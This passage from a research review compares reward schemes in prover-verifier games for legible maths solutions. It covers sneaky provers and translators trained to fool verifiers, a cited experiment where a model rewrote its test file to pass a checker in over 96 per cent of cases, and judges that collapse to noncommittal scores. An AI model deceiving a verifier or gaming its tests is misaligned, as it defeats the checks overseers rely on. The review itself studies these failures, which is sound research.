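The near-chance result in SRC's last round has at least two other possible explanations. A better verifier may cause the styles to converge, because a sneaky prover has to write like a helpful one once only careful, well-organised solutions score highly. Alternatively, the sneaky prover may still have been giving many correct answers. SRC can favour correct answers even in the sneaky role when the verifier is hard to fool, and two provers that both solve the problem correctly will write similar solutions.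 Kirchner and colleagues describe the small model's data as balanced between the roles, but not between correct and wrong solutions. Comparing only wrong solutions from both roles would help separate these explanations. A more direct test would be to penalise recognisable styles during CGC training and see whether the verifier improved.

### How fair the comparison was

Kirchner and colleagues describe SRC as the most effective of their rewards for improving legibility. They did not test CGC with humans, so the claim that SRC is better than CGC is an inference from how the models behaved in training. The inference is reasonable, since solutions in the SRC run were more legible when the verifier was more robust. But this link is not reliable, because retraining against the convincingness-only reward also made verifiers more robust, without a clear benefit to human readers.

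The tuning also favoured SRC. Kirchner and colleagues chose the mixture of earlier solutions in the verifier's data by checking whether robustness rose from round to round under SRC. They then reused that mixture for CGC and judged CGC largely by the same criterion. A mixture chosen for CGC might have produced a steadier rise. For example, if CGC's sneaky solutions quickly take on a recognisable style, the verifier might need a larger share of solutions from the starting model, whose mistakes lack that style. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that better tuning or more rounds might help, and the rise from round 5 suggests that CGC may work slowly rather than not at all.

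Even if SRC is better, the comparison does not show which part of its formula is responsible. Unlike CGC, SRC measures each score against the batch average, gives every below-average solution the same penalty, and penalises a misaligned solution more the more convincing it is. The argument about crude errors depends on the flat penalty for below-average solutions, so adding only that penalty to CGC would test the argument directly. Kim and Lee's later reward is close to this combination, with flat penalties for both role-misaligned solutions and below-average scores.

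## Later reproductions and related experiments

Kirchner and colleagues compared their rewards on GPT-4 models whose exact sizes they did not reveal, so nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the experiment exactly. In February 2026, Kim and Lee rebuilt the game with open models and proposed a way to avoid the game's loss of accuracy.

### The game with open models

Kim and Lee's prover was Llama-2-7B-chat, which has 7 billion parameters, and their verifier was Qwen2-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion. They used 16,000 problems from an enlarged version of the GSM collection, half for each model. They followed the original method as closely as they could, but made several changes:

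- They rescaled the verifier's scores in each batch to a standard deviation of 1, whereas the original SRC reward only subtracts the mean.
- They gave the sneaky prover the true answer, so that it knew which answer to avoid.
- They replaced proximal policy optimisation with REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, a simpler algorithm that compares each solution's reward with the average reward of the others in its batch.
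- They trained the verifier on single solutions instead of pairs.
- They wrote their own prompts.

Kim and Lee made the first two changes because training was too slow without them. The change to the verifier's loss probably matters least, since Kirchner and colleagues found the two losses interchangeable in early tests. The gap in ability between the models may matter more. This verifier has about a fifth of the prover's parameters and belongs to a newer model family, so the gap is much smaller than in the successful runs in the original study.

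The reproduction still showed two of the original patterns. Within a round, the helpful prover's accuracy began to fall after some training. The sneaky prover also eventually fell behind. In round 4, its solutions failed to reach the helpful prover's average score within eight passes through the training data, and Kim and Lee ended the game. They did not report a run with separate models for the two roles, which would have tested the original team's suspicion that sharing one model causes the fall in accuracy.

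The resulting prover solved 22.3 per cent of 1,024 test problems. The starting model solved 9.6 per cent, and the same model trained only for correctness solved 57.0 per cent. The game therefore produced about 27 per cent of the gain from training only for correctness, compared with roughly half in the OpenAI study.

### Solving first and translating afterwards

Kim and Lee's remedy was to divide the work between two models, as Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. They first trained a solver for correctness alone, then froze it. A second model, the translator, receives the problem and the solver's solution and rewrites the solution for the verifier. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer, whether or not it is right. In its sneaky role, it sees the true answer and must argue for a different one. The verifier learns to judge both kinds of translation, and the game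 continues in rounds as before.

Kim and Lee proved a theorem like the original one, with faithfulness in place of correctness. At equilibrium, the translator always keeps the solver's answer. The verifier accepts every correct translation and rejects every wrong solution, though the solver can still make mistakes.

After eight rounds, the faithful translator solved 56.9 per cent of the test problems, almost exactly the solver's score, and kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time. Its prompt contains the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, so the translator only has to copy one number correctly to match the solver's accuracy. Whether the method avoids the legibility tax therefore depends on whether the text above that number is easier to check.

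The comparison with the ordinary game is also uneven, because the ordinary prover again had no private space for working. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of the prover's low accuracy. Giving it such a space would show how much of the accuracy gap comes from the lack of one.

### The translator's reward

The translator's reward combines parts of SRC and CGC. For each problem and role, the translator writes four translations, and the training program rescales their verifier scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A translation with rescaled score s then earns:

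- −2, if it is not role-aligned
- −2, if it is role-aligned but s is 0 or lower
- s, if it is role-aligned and s is above 0
- −s instead of s, if it is a faithful translation of a wrong solver answer

The first rule works like CGC's gate, and the second and third come from SRC.

In principle, this combination avoids a weakness of each reward. In the sneaky role, a crude wrong answer earns −2, the same as a correct one, so the translator gains only if its wrong answer is convincing, which is not the case under CGC. A correct answer always earns the minimum reward in that role, so a good verifier cannot push the translator towards correct answers, whereas under SRC it can.

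Kim and Lee did not test whether these differences matter. They neither trained the translator with the original SRC or CGC reward nor compared SRC with CGC in the ordinary game. Nobody else appears to have published such a comparison since the OpenAI study.

The fourth rule seems intended to stop the faithful translator from making the solver's mistakes convincing, but its penalties are the wrong size for this. With four translations in a batch, s can never exceed about 1.7, so even the most convincing translation of a wrong answer gets a smaller penalty than an unconvincing one. If four faithful translations of a wrong answer have rescaled scores of 1.3, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.3, their rewards are −1.3, −0.4, −2 and −2. Because the training algorithm compares each reward with the others in the batch, it reinforces the two translations with above-average scores, especially the second, and discourages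 the other two. The translator therefore learns to make wrong answers moderately convincing. A smaller penalty for translations with below-average scores would weaken this incentive.

The rule also departs from the theory, so Kim and Lee's theorem does not cover the reward they used in training. In the theorem, a faithful translator always earns more for a more convincing translation, even when the solver is wrong. Kim and Lee note in their proof that in that case both roles are trying to fool the verifier.

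### Shorter translations and missing steps

Kim and Lee did not test their translations on people. They observed that the faithful translator's solutions generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds, and they published one worked example. The problem is to find the total number of books people borrowed from a library if they borrowed 42 yesterday and three times as many today. The right answer is 42 + 126 = 168.

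The trained solver's solution and the wordy translation from before the game both include this addition, but the faithful translation from round 8 omits it. Its first step gives the 42 books borrowed yesterday, its second calculates the 126 borrowed today, and its answer is 168. The sneaky translation from the same round has the same two steps, but its answer is 126.

The two solutions differ mainly in their last line, and the wrong answer follows more naturally from the working. A hurried reader who checks that the answer matches the last calculation would accept the wrong answer, 126, and reject the correct one, 168. To judge correctly, the reader has to notice that the question asks for a total and do the missing addition. Kim and Lee describe the final faithful translation as getting "straight to the point", but it leaves out the step that a reader most needs to check. The prompt had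 told the translator to make no logical leaps, so training seems to have made it follow that instruction less closely.

In their study of reasoning models, Roytburg and colleagues warn that reasoning can be coherent from line to line and still skip a step that only a strong model can fill in. Measures of length do not detect such gaps and can even give higher scores to reasoning that contains them.

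The verifier's training labels may help explain the omission. They depend only on the final answer, so training does not directly teach the verifier to mark down a correct solution for a missing step. If the verifier can do the addition itself, it can judge the solution without that step. Kim and Lee do not report how many of the problems their verifier could solve alone, so it may have been too capable to stand in for a reader who needs every step. They also tried a smaller verifier, Qwen2-0.5B, in a preliminary experiment but saw only limited improvement in legibility. The example shows that shorter solutions are not always easier to check, though a single example cannot show how often the translator drops steps.

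### Multiplying and adding rewards

In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) directly compared two ways to combine correctness with a learned score, using a different kind of game. They trained a language model alongside a discriminator, a second model that learns to tell example solutions from generated ones. Their method multiplies a correctness reward of 1 or 0 by the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the solution is one of the examples. As with CGC, the learned score counts only if the solution is correct. The alternative they tested adds the two numbers.

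The choice made a large difference on an arithmetic task with a flawed checker. The model had to write a program that combined a few numbers to reach a target, and return it with an unchanged test file. The checker ran whatever test file the model returned, so the model could pass by rewriting the test. After ordinary training on examples and then training on the checker's verdicts, the model cheated in more than 96 per cent of cases, even with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. With the multiplied reward, although a tenth of the example solutions were cheats, the model cheated in about 1 per cent of cases and its true accuracy rose from 20 to 60 per cent.

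When Damani and colleagues added the rewards instead of multiplying them, a cheating solution still earned 1 from the checker after the discriminator had learned to recognise it. Multiplying them brought the solution's reward close to zero. On a second task, fixing bugs in programs, the choice of formula made little difference. Small edits look more like human fixes, so the discriminator's score encouraged them under either formula.

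These results do not show that CGC would beat SRC. The OpenAI game graded solutions against known answers, so its prover could not earn credit for correctness by tampering with a test. Damani and colleagues' setup had no sneaky role, so no model earned a reward for crude wrong answers. Their discriminator scored how closely a solution resembled the examples, which may have little to do with how easily a reader can check it.

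Another of their experiments is more relevant to CGC, whose verifier Kirchner and colleagues suspected of relying on superficial clues. When the discriminator read whole short stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the language model's stories swung between long and short in response. Training became steadier when the discriminator read summaries of plot, style and tone instead. Rewriting all solutions in a uniform style before the verifier reads them might therefore help CGC, provided the rewriting does not correct the solutions' errors.

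### Trivial solutions and noncommittal scores

Training can also go wrong when neither side is supposed to deceive the other. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to write programs and to score pairs of its own programs. The model earns 1 for a program that passes every test and 0 otherwise. It also earns a reward when its scores are close to the truth.

Singh and colleagues warn that training the judge on pairs in which both programs are wrong may make the model drift towards writing empty programs, which are easy to reject and so earn it a high reward as a judge. To prevent this, they train the judge only on pairs with at least one correct program. The reward for writing programs doesn't directly encourage empty ones, so any pressure towards them would have to come through the weights that writing and judging share.

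This concern resembles the one about CGC, since a judge learns little from wrong solutions that are too easy to reject. Singh and colleagues address it by choosing the training data rather than changing the reward for writing programs. A similar filter could remove crude wrong solutions from the verifier's data under CGC.

Singh and colleagues also had to stop the judge from giving every program a middling score. Let v be the judge's score, from 0 to 1, and let y be 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. The judge's reward for each program is 1 − |v − y| if v is within 0.2 of y, and 0 otherwise. They report that without this cut-off the judge learns to score everything around 0.5. In a version that judged programs one at a time, removing the cut-off also made the quality of the programs collapse.

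They explain the middling scores as a way to avoid being very wrong, but this explanation is incomplete. Without the cut-off, if a program has probability p of being correct, a judge that gives it a score of v earns an average reward of (1 − p) + v(2p − 1). A score of 0.5 is therefore never better on average than committing to the likelier verdict. But when p is 0.5, every score earns the same average reward, so a judge that cannot yet tell good programs from bad has no incentive to commit. The cut-off creates that incentive by giving middling scores no reward.

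Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, used a reward that favours middling scores when the judge is uncertain. They tested a form of debate in which a prover breaks a claim into smaller claims and an estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then chooses which smaller claim to break down further, ideally one the estimator has misjudged. The estimator's penalty is the squared difference between its probability and the truth, so its average penalty is lowest when it reports its honest belief. The prover earns a reward for exposing the estimator's errors and for breaking claims down in ways that lead to correct answers.

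With a 1-billion-parameter model in each role, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent with no clear upward trend, and the prover's average reward remained mostly negative. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did little better. In a sample debate, the estimator's probabilities were all near 0.5, and the prover's smaller claims were barely relevant to the claims they were meant to support.

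Guan and Hou's prover barely changed from its starting point. This looks more like a failure to learn much at all than the outcome described in their abstract, in which the models settled into strategies that exploit the estimator or convey no information. The prover may have changed so little partly because they updated it only every fifth iteration, about 20 times in a run of 100, whereas the OpenAI provers trained for thousands of steps. Guan and Hou attribute the result to a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way language models learn, but small models, noisy labels and short training could also explain it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how this reward would affect a prover that could learn from it.
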